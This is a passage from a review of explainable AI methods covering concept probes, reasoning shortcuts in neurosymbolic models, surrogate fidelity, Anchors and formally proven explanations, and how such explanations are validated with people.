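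Layers of the same network can also disagree about a concept's effect. In a network trained on Elements, a cross shape made a certain class more likely according to one layer's scores, but less likely according to the next layer's. Probes at every layer detected shapes with over 93% accuracy, so probe accuracy did not reveal the disagreement. Nicolson and colleagues also compared layers in a network trained on ImageNet, using six classes and 16 concepts. For 14% of the scores, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest about the direction of the effect. The figure for Elements was 23%.

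In their medical example, they trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and then trained vectors for features that dermatologists look for. With random skin images as counterexamples, the probes for these features were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the counterexamples were images that experts had marked as lacking the feature. But the vector for regular blood vessel structures was now most similar to the one for *irregular* structures, perhaps because the two shared their counterexamples.

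Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could support a meaningful explanation, which seems right. The TCAV scores still looked sensible, because atypical and irregular features pushed the network towards "malignant", as a dermatologist would expect. A reader who judged the explanation by its medical plausibility would have accepted it.

The vector also depends on chance, because a different random seed selects different counterexamples, so 30 vectors were trained for each concept. For black corners in the image, which have nothing to do with the disease, the average score suggested that the network was sensitive to them, but the scores varied so much that the evidence was weak. For a ruler in the picture, two layers gave opposite results, although the accuracy of their probes differed by less than one percentage point.

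Wagner and Garcez don't calculate TCAV scores, so the contradictions between layers don't directly affect their truth values. Those values do depend on entanglement and the choice of counterexamples, which change what a probe detects. If many of the 150 equid examples were zebras, the equid probe might partly detect stripes, and "equid and stripe" would count the same evidence twice. Pictures of plain brown horses and striped shirts would test this. The horses should score high on equid and low on stripe, and the shirts should score low on equid and high on stripe.

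### Right answers from wrong symbols

Probes start from examples of their concepts, but many neurosymbolic systems have only the correct final answers and a set of rules, so their networks must learn values for the symbols in between. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a solution that fits the training data as well as any model could but whose concepts don't match the true ones. Better training or more data of the same kind won't remove a shortcut, because it already scores as well as possible on the training objective.

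The smallest case needs two bits. A network sees two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and a rule says that the answer is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Training provides the right answers but never says what the digits are. Suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| Digits in the picture | Symbols in the model | Model's answer | Correct answer |
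|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets every answer right but misreads every digit, even though its training data had no errors and covered all four cases. If the network reads each digit separately, this misreading is the only shortcut. If it reads both digits together, it can read each of the four pairs as either of two pairs that give the same answer. That makes 2⁴ = 16 solutions, of which 15 are shortcuts.

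*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, exclusive-or gives the same result when both bits flip. Similarly, a rule about the difference between two times on a clock face still holds if both times move forward by an hour. The paper uses a logic solver to list every reading of the symbols that satisfies the rules. If the intended reading is the only one, the task has no shortcuts. Researchers can run this check before training a network.

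MNIST-Add, a standard benchmark, replaces exclusive-or with addition. The network sees two handwritten digits and learns from their sum. Marconato and colleagues discuss a miniature version with just two training examples, "4, 5" with the sum 9 and "3, 2" with the sum 5. They also consider adding a second answer for each pair, either whether the first digit is larger or what the product is. The accuracies below follow from arithmetic, for a network that reads each digit separately:

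| Answers used in training | A reading that fits | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2→4, 3→1, 4→3, 5→6 | 100% | 0% |
| Sum, and whether the first is larger | 2→1, 3→4, 4→3, 5→6 | 100% | 0% |
| Sum and product | 2→3, 3→2, 4→5, 5→4 | 100% | 0% |
| All three | Only the correct reading | 100% | 100% |

With just these two examples, the network can swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 and still get the sums and products right, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on the order of the digits. So the sum and product together do not leave only the correct reading here, although Marconato and colleagues say they do. Asking which digit is larger settles the order.

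More varied examples would also help. The full version of MNIST-Add has no shortcuts for a network that reads each digit separately. For instance, a pair of 4s with the sum 8 forces the network to read that digit as 4. No pair does this in exclusive-or, because two 0s and two 1s give the same answer.

Real images are harder to analyse in this way. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) released rsbench, a set of shortcut-prone tasks with tools for measuring concept quality. Their experiments led them to call obtaining good concepts a "far-from-solved problem" for both purely neural and neurosymbolic models. Marconato and colleagues cite many benchmark results in which ordinary training produced shortcuts, but add that it is difficult to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

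A shortcut does no harm if people only want correct answers to the same kind of question. It matters when someone reads the symbols as an explanation or uses them with a new rule. For example, engineers might move the network from the car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights into an ambulance, with a rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on when there are people in the road.

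Even an accurate symbol can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem known as *concept leakage*. Suppose the symptom checker's fever symbol is 0.91 for feverish patients on one ward and 0.97 for feverish patients elsewhere. A reader takes both values to mean "fever", but a later stage that receives the exact numbers can use the difference to distinguish the wards and treat their patients differently. A simple test is to round the symbols to 0 or 1. If the system's accuracy falls, the decimals carried information that the explanation left out.

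### What removes shortcuts, and at what cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. Marconato and colleagues compare this with other methods on variants of MNIST-Add, two sets of artificial scenes (Kandinsky and CLEVR), and BDD-OIA, which uses dashcam images from real driving.

| Remedy | Reported effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Prevented all shortcuts on the digits and both artificial sets, but not on driving | People must label the concepts |
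| A few labelled examples per concept, used as prototypes | Same pattern | Images of a concept must form a distinct cluster in the network |
| Several tasks that share concepts | Prevented all shortcuts on the digits; no results for the rest | Correct answers for every task |
| Models that signal uncertainty | Prevents none, but flags doubtful concepts | More computation |

The failure on driving matters most for explanation because driving is the task closest to a real use. Labels are not always enough, since a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations of concepts and get others wrong. Ruling this out could mean labelling every combination, of which 20 yes-or-no concepts have over a million. Large pretrained models could supply labels cheaply, but they make mistakes even on basic concepts.

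*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of concept labels and of another remedy, reconstruction, which requires the network to redraw its input from the symbols. Reconstruction stops a network from reading every digit as 0, because the symbols would no longer show which digit to draw. It still allows the inverted exclusive-or model, which can learn to draw a 0 whenever its symbol is 1.

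When extra rules are available, adding them takes less work. A rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once can break the symmetry between red lights and pedestrians, as long as the training images include pedestrians at green lights. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* includes an algorithm that adds constraints until the shortcuts are gone. But someone still has to know that the added rules are true, and some tasks, such as addition, can't be given extra rules without changing what they mean.

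Even if shortcuts remain, uncertainty estimates can show which concepts are doubtful. The bears method trains several networks on the same task and pushes them towards different solutions. On the exclusive-or task, some networks would read the digits correctly and others would swap 0 and 1, so their average would give each digit about a 50% chance of being a 1, even though the answer would still be right. In experiments, bears identified doubtful concepts better than other methods of estimating uncertainty, and 5 to 10 networks were enough. A newer method, NeSyDM, gets similar or better results from a single, more complex network.

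A simple network can't represent this kind of uncertainty if it treats the two digits as independent. Given the picture "1, 0", it should assign a 50% probability to each of "1, 0" and "0, 1". With independent 50% chances for each digit, it would also assign 25% each to "0, 0" and "1, 1", so half of the probability would go to the wrong answer. Agreement among several networks doesn't prove that their concepts are correct, since they may all have learned the same shortcut. The uncertainty is still useful for choosing what to label. Marconato and colleagues report that asking people to label the most uncertain concepts dealt with shortcuts using fewer labels than standard selection methods.

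### Would a person with queries notice?

Wagner and Garcez discuss shortcuts in one paragraph, which they added after a reviewer raised concept leakage and reasoning shortcuts, according to Wagner's response to the journal's reviewers (*NAI Review Revision*, 2024). In that response, Wagner writes that their approach "may" reduce the risk. In the published article, Wagner and Garcez write that having a person in the loop is "expected to mitigate" it by bringing the model's interpretations as close as possible to human ones "according to the satisfiability metric", meaning the truth value. They report no experiment on this.

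The exclusive-or model shows why truth values can't establish whether a symbol means what its name says. If a user queries the rule "the answer is 1 exactly when the two digits differ", the truth value is 1 for both the correct model and the inverted one. When the four pairs are equally common, inverting the symbols changes which picture has which values, but the full list of symbol values and answers stays the same except for its order. "For all" ignores that order, so every "for all" query about the two symbols and the answer has exactly the same truth value for both models.

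Fuzzy truth values don't change this. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) notes that softening the logic usually preserves the best solutions, including the unintended ones. More generally, it predicts shortcuts wherever training doesn't measure the quality of the concepts.

A user can still discover that a symbol doesn't match its name by checking a single image, for example if the image shows a 1 and the model labels it 0. Wagner and Garcez's system allows this check because it can evaluate a predicate on an individual image. The information comes from the user, who knows what the image shows and is in effect supplying concept labels one image at a time.

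Other shortcuts are harder to find this way. Suppose the car's red-light symbol is wrong only when there is a pedestrian and no red light, and that 2% of the images show this. Someone who inspects 50 random images has a 36% chance of seeing none of them, and would need to inspect about 150 to reduce that chance to 5%. She could search for pedestrians at green lights instead, but only if she already suspected the confusion. Uncertainty estimates like those bears provides could direct her to these images.

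Wagner and Garcez could also have made a better defence by pointing out that their probes learn from labelled examples, so the symbols don't start out as free as those in the digit tasks. But the risk returns with retraining, which changes the activations that the probes read. A network could satisfy the rule added for the quagga by making the black-and-white probe respond to brown stripes. The zebra output dropped, so this can't be all that happened, but Wagner and Garcez don't report the black-and-white value, which would have been worth checking.

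### When a model's concept matches a person's

Marconato and colleagues describe the relation between true and learned concepts as a map from each combination of true values to the values that the model assigns. The learned concepts match the true ones if the map leaves every combination unchanged, so that a picture of "1, 0" always gets the symbols 1 and 0.

A weaker condition is often enough. If each learned symbol corresponds to exactly one true concept, and each value of that concept to exactly one value of the symbol, a person can recover the meaning by renaming. The inverted exclusive-or model meets this condition, since swapping the names 0 and 1 repairs it completely. The car's red-light symbol doesn't, because it responds to two concepts, and no new name would separate them. A network that reads every digit as 0 also fails, because it gives different digits the same value. Checking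 the condition requires concept labels, and the condition can still fail for combinations that the labelled images don't include.

In this account, somebody must decide what the true concepts are. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* says that a model with correct concepts is interpretable as long as the people involved understand those concepts, but two people may understand them differently. If the labels count a cyclist pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and a reader doesn't, the model's symbol can match the labels perfectly and still mislead the reader.

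## Approximate rules and exact explanations

A rule can misdescribe the network even if every symbol in it means what its name suggests. Most extracted rules approximate the network's behavior, but some researchers instead try to prove that certain features guarantee a particular output.

### Fitting a surrogate and scoring it

To fit a surrogate decision tree, a researcher runs the network on a collection of inputs and labels each input with the network's output instead of the true answer. An algorithm looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates inputs with different labels, splits the collection by the answer, and repeats the search in each part until the tree reaches a size limit. Each final branch is assigned the network's most common output for the inputs that reach it. A good surrogate therefore reproduces the network's errors, such as wrongly refusing a loan.

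The researcher then compares the surrogate E with the network B on n cases that played no part in the fitting:

fidelity = (cases where E and B give the same output) / n

Two further scores describe a single rule of the form "if A, then c":

coverage = (cases that meet A) / (all cases)

precision = (cases that meet A and get output c from the network) / (cases that meet A)

Suppose a bank's network decides 10,000 loan applications. The rule "if income is below 20,000, refuse" applies to 1,000 of them, and the network refuses 950 of those. The rule's coverage is 10% and its precision is 95%.

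Suppose a complete surrogate tree for this network disagrees with it on 300 of the 10,000 applications, so the tree's fidelity is 97%. If 150 of those disagreements fall in a group of 200 applicants, such as people who recently moved to the country, fidelity in that group is only 25%, and reversing the tree's answers there would match the network more often. For the other 9,800 applicants, fidelity is about 98.5%. The low fidelity in the small group barely affects the overall score, because a group that makes up 2% of the cases can lower the score by at most two percentage points.

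Such gaps are smaller in real surrogates. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) fitted sparse decision trees and another simple type of model to black-box classifiers, and found gaps of up to 13.5% between a subgroup's fidelity and the average. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the largest such gap as a standard measure, which would be 72 percentage points in the invented example.

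### Perfect fidelity for the wrong reason

Even perfect fidelity doesn't show that a network uses the same features as its surrogate. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that always have the same value. The network uses only the second feature and the surrogate uses only the first, but fidelity is 100% because their outputs always match.

For the bank, the two features might be birthplace and whether the applicant has a credit file. If every applicant born abroad lacks a file and everyone else has one, a network that refuses people born abroad makes the same decisions on this data as one that refuses people without a file. The first network would still refuse an applicant born abroad who gets a file.

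Lakkaraju and Bastani also show that misleading explanations exist even when the correlation is imperfect, as long as a model can approximately reconstruct the forbidden feature from the permitted ones and a simple rule set can imitate that model well.

They then built such explanations and tested them on people. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features each. They asked 47 law students which features a bail classifier should and shouldn't use. The students were clearest that it shouldn't use race or gender, and they most wanted it to consider prior jail terms and previous failures to appear in court.

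Lakkaraju and Bastani did the opposite. Their classifier used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. One of its rules labelled African American men who paid no rent as risky. To explain the classifier, they adapted MUSE, a method that searches for a short set of nested if-then rules with high fidelity. They deleted all candidate conditions that mentioned race or gender and rewarded rule sets that mentioned the features the students wanted.

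In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier or one of three rule sets, then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First rule set | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second rule set | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
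| Third rule set | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

There were only about ten students per row, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. Fidelity was nearly the same for all three rule sets, so it can't explain the difference. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

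This deception required only ordinary surrogate fitting with a restricted vocabulary, plus the reward for popular features, and the first rule set was made without that reward. An honest user could get a similar result by accident. Someone who queried a network as Wagner and Garcez do, but didn't think to probe for race, would get formulas without race in them.

Letting people query explanations may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore different explanations of the classifier, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much. Both tests also measured trust, so neither shows whether the students could have predicted the classifier's decisions.

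### Rules tested on samples

Surrogates describe the whole network, but a rule can also explain a single output. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for a short rule that holds for the given input. When the rule also holds for a similar input, the network nearly always gives the same output. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which the network rated as positive, the rule is that the words "not" and "bad" are present.

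The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everything. In each round, the algorithm adds a feature of the case to its candidate rules, generates altered versions of the case that still meet each rule, and runs the network on them. It keeps the ten most precise candidates and continues until it is confident that a rule's precision is at least 95%. If several rules qualify, it picks the one with the highest coverage. This preference is necessary because, as *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) points out, a rule that fits only the original case is perfectly precise but useless.

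Sampling can put an upper bound on a rule's error rate at a given confidence level. If a rule fails on a share p of the cases it applies to, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent samples of those cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. If 300 samples contain no counterexample, the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

Only samples that meet the rule's condition count towards n. In the earlier invented example, 60 of 3,000 pictures showed striped horse-like animals, so even finding no errors among those 60 would only have shown that the error rate was below about 5%.

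The bound also assumes that the researcher chose the rule before drawing the samples. A rule that fails 5% of the time has a 0.6% chance of showing no failures in 100 samples, so if an algorithm tries 1,000 such rules, about six will show none. Anchors uses statistical methods designed for choosing among candidate rules. A simpler safeguard is to test the final rule on fresh samples.

The result holds only for the distribution that the samples came from, so drawing more samples would not help if that distribution is wrong. For text, Anchors replaces the other words with similar ones. For tables, it fixes the features in the rule and takes the rest from real rows. For images, it keeps part of the picture and lays another image over the rest, which Ribeiro and colleagues admit is "quite unrealistic". They say that choosing realistic alterations is an open problem for all methods of this kind.

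### Searching for counterexamples

For some models, a researcher can check a rule on every possible input without trying them one at a time. She writes the model as a logical formula, then adds the rule's conditions and the requirement that the output differ from the one the rule predicts. A program called a solver then either finds an input that meets all these conditions, which is a counterexample, or proves that there isn't one.

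Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied this to boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. Their introductory example is a tiny model that uses seven features to sort animals into seven classes. The model labels a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this label with the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. But a toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, and the model labels it an amphibian.

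The model uses milk but not hair or teeth. Hair and milk tend to occur together in real animals, so a method that samples real animals can't easily separate their effects on the model's output.

They then checked explanations of larger models, with 50 trees per class, on five datasets. They included LIME, an older method that approximates a model near one case with a weighted sum of features. The last two columns compare the lengths of the rules from Anchors and the explanations the solver had proved correct.

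| Dataset | Anchors: share with a counterexample | LIME: share with a counterexample | Anchors: average features | Proved: average features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

A single counterexample is enough for a rule to fail this check, but Anchors only targets a precision of 95%, so a rule could fail and still meet that target. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) used estimated counts of inputs to calculate each rule's precision, which is the share of inputs meeting the rule's condition that get the stated output. The paper used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all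 either 1 or −1, because a logical formula can represent such a network exactly.

Even this count is approximate. The counting program adds random constraints that each remove about half of the remaining solutions, as *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) explains. When only a small number of solutions, k, remain after m constraints, it estimates the total as k · 2ᵐ. Narodytska and colleagues ran the program with a loose theoretical guarantee, but they cite tests with an actual error of about 4%.

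One study examined Anchors rules for 300 cases from each of three datasets. Their reported precision averaged about 0.99. The average difference between reported and counted precision was 0.13 for lending, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.34 for adult income, which puts the counted precision for adult income at about 0.65.

The count gives every combination of features the same weight, including some that hardly occur in real life, such as a female husband, so neither result means that Anchors sampled incorrectly. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied their rules to held-out real rows, the rules matched the model's output 93.4% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and model. The later checks used different models, but the most likely explanation for the difference is that the rules work well for people like those in the data and much less well for other combinations of features.

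Unlikely combinations aren't the whole explanation. The toad was an ordinary row in the data. Narodytska and colleagues also repeated the count using only inputs that differed from the original case in at most half of the remaining features, and the differences fell to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

The wording in *Anchors* is also stronger than its numerical claim. It describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) takes this literally and argues that such a rule should pass the exact check. If Ribeiro and colleagues had claimed only that the output stayed the same in at least 95% of altered cases, a counterexample wouldn't contradict them.

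Later work has narrowed the gap between the two approaches. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) looks for small sets of features that fix the output with a stated probability, and measures that probability by counting for binarized networks and by sampling for random forests. In preliminary tests, the two measures gave similar results for probability thresholds up to 0.97. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* adds certificates that a separate program can check, so users don't have to trust the counting program. Sampled rules remain in use because they work with any model, and *MAnchors* (2025) computes them faster by reusing earlier rules.

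### Explanations with a guarantee

A solver can also build an explanation from scratch. For a case v with output c, a formal *abductive explanation* is a set X of features with two properties:

- for every possible input x, if x has the same values as v on all the features in X, the model's output for x is c
- no smaller part of X has the first property

The algorithm finds one by starting with all the features of the case and trying to drop each in turn. A feature stays if the solver finds that the output could change without it. In the animal model, a bear's explanation shrinks to a single feature, milk, because milk gives the mammal class a score that no other class can beat.

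For the pit viper, Ignatiev and colleagues report six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, and a tail. The published scores imply that "venomous" can replace "tail" and that no other minimal sets exist. The algorithm's answer depends on which of these two features it tests for removal first.

The formal literature uses these alternatives to define relevance strictly. A feature is *relevant* to an output if it belongs to at least one minimal explanation, *necessary* if it belongs to all of them, and *irrelevant* if it belongs to none. For the pit viper, tail and venom are relevant but not necessary, the other five features are necessary, and hair and teeth are irrelevant. In the bail study, prior jail terms were irrelevant in this sense because the classifier never used them, yet they appeared in a rule set with 98.2% fidelity.

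Wagner and Garcez use "relevant" more loosely when they call first-order logic a "relevant approximation". Neither a fuzzy truth value nor a fidelity score shows that a feature is relevant in the strict sense. A single minimal explanation proves that its own features are relevant, but the features it leaves out may also be relevant.

### Explaining the symbolic part first

Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, extend these guarantees to hybrids in which a network reads several images separately and a symbolic program reasons about the results. They first find a minimal set of symbols that guarantees the program's output. Then they explain only the images that produced those symbols, by finding a minimal set of pixels in each that guarantees the network's reading.

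In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether the first of two handwritten binary numbers is greater than the second. The numbers are 000 and 101, so the answer is no. The leading 0 of the first number and the leading 1 of the second are enough to guarantee this, because whatever the other digits are, the first number is at most 3 and the second is at least 4. The images of the other four digits therefore don't need to be explained.

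In a larger test, a network classifies the 25 cells of a game board as empty, player, ghost or flag, and a program finds the length of the shortest path from player to flag that avoids the ghosts. On average, fewer than five cells were enough to explain the answer. Combining the sets for the separate images gives a minimal explanation of the whole system, provided the network classifies each image independently.

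The second step is much harder. A guaranteed explanation for the game board contained 1,617 of the 10,000 pixels on average and took over eight minutes to compute, even though the network had only one layer of 128 units. Purely neural systems with similar accuracy on these tasks were too large to explain in a reasonable time with the verification program. A weaker guarantee, which covers only images within a set distance of the original, reduced the average to 1,033 pixels but did not shorten the computation on this task.

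The order in which the algorithm tries to drop pixels also affects the picture the reader sees. Starting at the top left leaves an explanation concentrated towards the bottom. Paul and colleagues therefore drop pixels near the edges and dark pixels first, which they say gives a better visual representation. All of these orders produce valid explanations, so the choice depends on what looks right to people. Paul and colleagues judged this themselves, without testing readers.

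The guarantee covers what the network will output, not whether the symbol's name matches what the network detected. For the car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights, a solver could prove that certain pixels guarantee the symbol "red light". If those pixels lay on a pedestrian, an attentive reader might notice the mistake, but the proof would still be valid.

### Pixels or concepts

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that pixels are the wrong level of description for a human reader, however strong the proof. Few people could use a list of 1,617 pixels to predict what the network would do with another board. The objection doesn't apply to the symbolic step, since "the first number starts with 0 and the second with 1" is both exact and readable. It also hardly applies to tables, whose features already have names,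 although nine conditions for a credit decision may be too many for some readers.

Soria and colleagues work with networks that compare parts of an image to *prototypes*, pieces of training images that represent a class. Such a network typically explains its output by showing the prototypes with the highest similarity scores. In their invented example, a network labels a bird a royal penguin and explains the label by the bird's high similarity score, 8, for a royal penguin's beak. The bird scores 1 and 3 for two emperor penguin features. A second bird has the same beak score but scores 6 and 7 for those two features, and the network labels it an emperor penguin, even though the explanation given for the first bird is also true of the second.

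Their alternative adds information about other similarity scores until only one output is possible. It uses geometry to limit what the remaining scores could be and doesn't need a solver. But the prototypes have no names, so a reader of a real explanation would have to work out what each one represents. Soria and colleagues added labels such as "royal beak" to make the example easier to follow.

Explanations that use named concepts would be easier to read. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for a minimal set of concepts that preserves the network's output when all other concepts are erased from its activations. In one example, the concept "harbour" is enough to preserve the label "ship". They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to get a direction for each concept from captions.

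This guarantee depends on several approximations. As with probes, a concept's direction may not match its name, and Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that erasing one concept can change the strength of others. A complete check would cover every combination of erased concepts, which is over a million for 20 concepts. They instead run part of the network once, assuming that if the network gives its original output with some concepts erased, restoring any of them won't change that output. Their experiments support this assumption, but they don't prove it. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) also claim guarantees of sufficiency and minimality for concepts, which they present as heatmaps over the image.

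For images, an explanation can give either a strong guarantee about pixels, which are hard to interpret, or a guarantee about concepts, which is only as reliable as the match between each concept and its name.

### Which claims need a proof

An approximation is enough for many purposes. The bank in the invented example can check that its rules matched the network on 97% of last year's applications by counting the matches. To claim that the rules also work for recent arrivals, it has to count the matches for that group separately, and a group of 200 is large enough to reveal a failure as bad as the one described.

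A statement about future applicants needs a bound on how often the network breaks the rule. The bank could claim that the network follows a rule at least 99% of the time if it tested about 300 fresh applications that meet the rule's condition and found no exceptions. It would also have to state the assumption that next year's applicants resemble the sample.

"Changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision" is a claim about every possible input. The bank would need a proof to establish it, because testing samples could only refute it by finding a counterexample. The same applies to Wagner and Garcez's conclusion that their network classifies any striped horse-like object as a zebra.

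Even if the bank proved that its network never uses an applicant's recorded sex, the network could still treat women differently by using occupation or first name as a proxy for sex. To rule this out, the bank would have to define the unfairness it wants to exclude and then check the network's decisions for it.

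## How these methods are usually validated

Researchers mostly support their explanations with examples, numbers computed from the model, or the approval of a few experts. Few check whether people who read an explanation can predict the model's next decision. A bank, for example, could prove that a loan rule holds for every possible applicant and still not know whether the rule helps a loan officer make that prediction.

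### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | The system gives right answers on test data | That its symbols are right, since a reasoning shortcut also gives right answers |
| Fidelity | A surrogate gives the same outputs as the network on the cases tested | That the network uses the same features, or that anyone can follow the surrogate |
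| Rule length | How much a reader has to take in | Whether the reader takes it in correctly |
| Constraint satisfaction | The outputs obey the stated conditions on the data tested | That the symbols mean what their names say, or that people want these conditions |
| Agreement with expert knowledge | The explanation fits what experts believe about the subject | That the network works that way |
| Chosen examples | The method can produce a sensible explanation | How often it does |
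| Simulated users | A program can use the explanation to predict the network's output | Whether people can |
| A language model as judge | The explanation gets a good rating from that model | Whether it helps readers, unless someone has checked the ratings against readers |
| Human participants | Whatever their task measures, such as preference, trust or understanding | Anything their task doesn't measure |

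Rule length is a convenient but unreliable substitute for comprehension. A program can count conditions, but an author can shorten a rule by giving several conditions one name. For example, "If the patient is frail, advise against surgery" has a single condition, but a surgeon who reads it still doesn't know which patients the network classifies as frail.

A worse problem with relying on expert agreement is that experts can approve false explanations and reject true ones. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A radiologist would approve of a false explanation that mentioned cloudy lungs and would probably reject a true one that mentioned the marker. Expert approval is therefore least reliable when the network has learned something it shouldn't have, which is when people most need an explanation. The melanoma vectors that looked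 medically sensible and the bail rules that persuaded law students both fit this pattern.

Comparing explanations with expert knowledge is also the most common check, at least in a small survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had evaluated the explanations in a recent project. Fifteen had compared them with expert knowledge, twelve had used a quantitative metric, and four had run a user study. Eight hadn't evaluated correctness at all, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because the explanations matched their expectations. About three-quarters of the 34 said the method had helped them significantly or moderately, although 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues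 warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

Testing an explanation with simulated users is more informative than asking people whether they approve of it. A program receives the explanation and tries to predict the network's output. If it does no better than without the explanation, the explanation may contain little that a person could use either. Simulation is therefore an easy way to discard bad candidates, but it can't show whether a tired nurse will correctly read a rule with nine conditions.

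Researchers could use a computed score as evidence of human understanding if they first showed that the two are correlated. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating properties such as brevity and stability as hypotheses to test for each task. To test fidelity, a bank could give three groups of loan officers rule lists that match the network's decisions 80%, 90% and 99% of the time, then compare how well each group predicts those decisions. If the predictions improve with fidelity, researchers studying similar tasks would have some reason to report fidelity instead of running a new experiment.

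Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that researchers expect more correct explanations to produce better understanding, but that no earlier experiment had tested this directly by controlling how correct the explanations were. They ran such an experiment with 200 people.

### How often researchers test readers

The most relevant count for symbolic methods comes from Stan and colleagues. They started with about 50,000 records, analysed 393 papers in full, and kept 273 peer-reviewed studies from January 2017 to June 2025. For each study they recorded details including the kind of model, the symbolic form, the scope of the explanation and the evaluation method. They conclude that evaluation practices vary widely and that "human-subject studies are scarce".

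Researchers measure different things depending on the design. According to Stan and colleagues, papers on extraction emphasise how faithfully a surrogate imitates the network, and papers on injection mostly aim for constraint satisfaction and robustness. Papers on hybrids report that the system needs less data and that its reasoning is traceable. Researchers can establish all of these without showing an explanation to anyone.

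Stan and colleagues also write in their introduction that symbolic explanations align more closely with human reasoning than highlighted pixels or input features do. That may be true, but the literature has too few human studies to provide much support for it. Their recommendations for high-stakes uses include user studies or procedures designed around auditors.

Counts for explainable AI as a whole differ by a factor of almost 30:

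| Count | Papers examined | Share that tested people |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a general database | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | 11% |
| The same method, computer vision | Related papers from CVPR 2025 | 19% |
| The same method, language | Related papers from ACL 2025 | 20% |
| Nauta and colleagues | About 300 from leading AI conferences | About 20% |

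The lowest figure is the best known because it is in its source's title. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human testing or feedback. Three people scored each one, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 reported some kind of human study of the method.

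The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and so missed any paper that describes its experiment only in the main text. It also required a word like "human" or "user" shortly before one like "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The search terms did not include "user study", a standard name for this kind of research, or "participants". The sentence in which Baer and colleagues announce their user study would not have matched.

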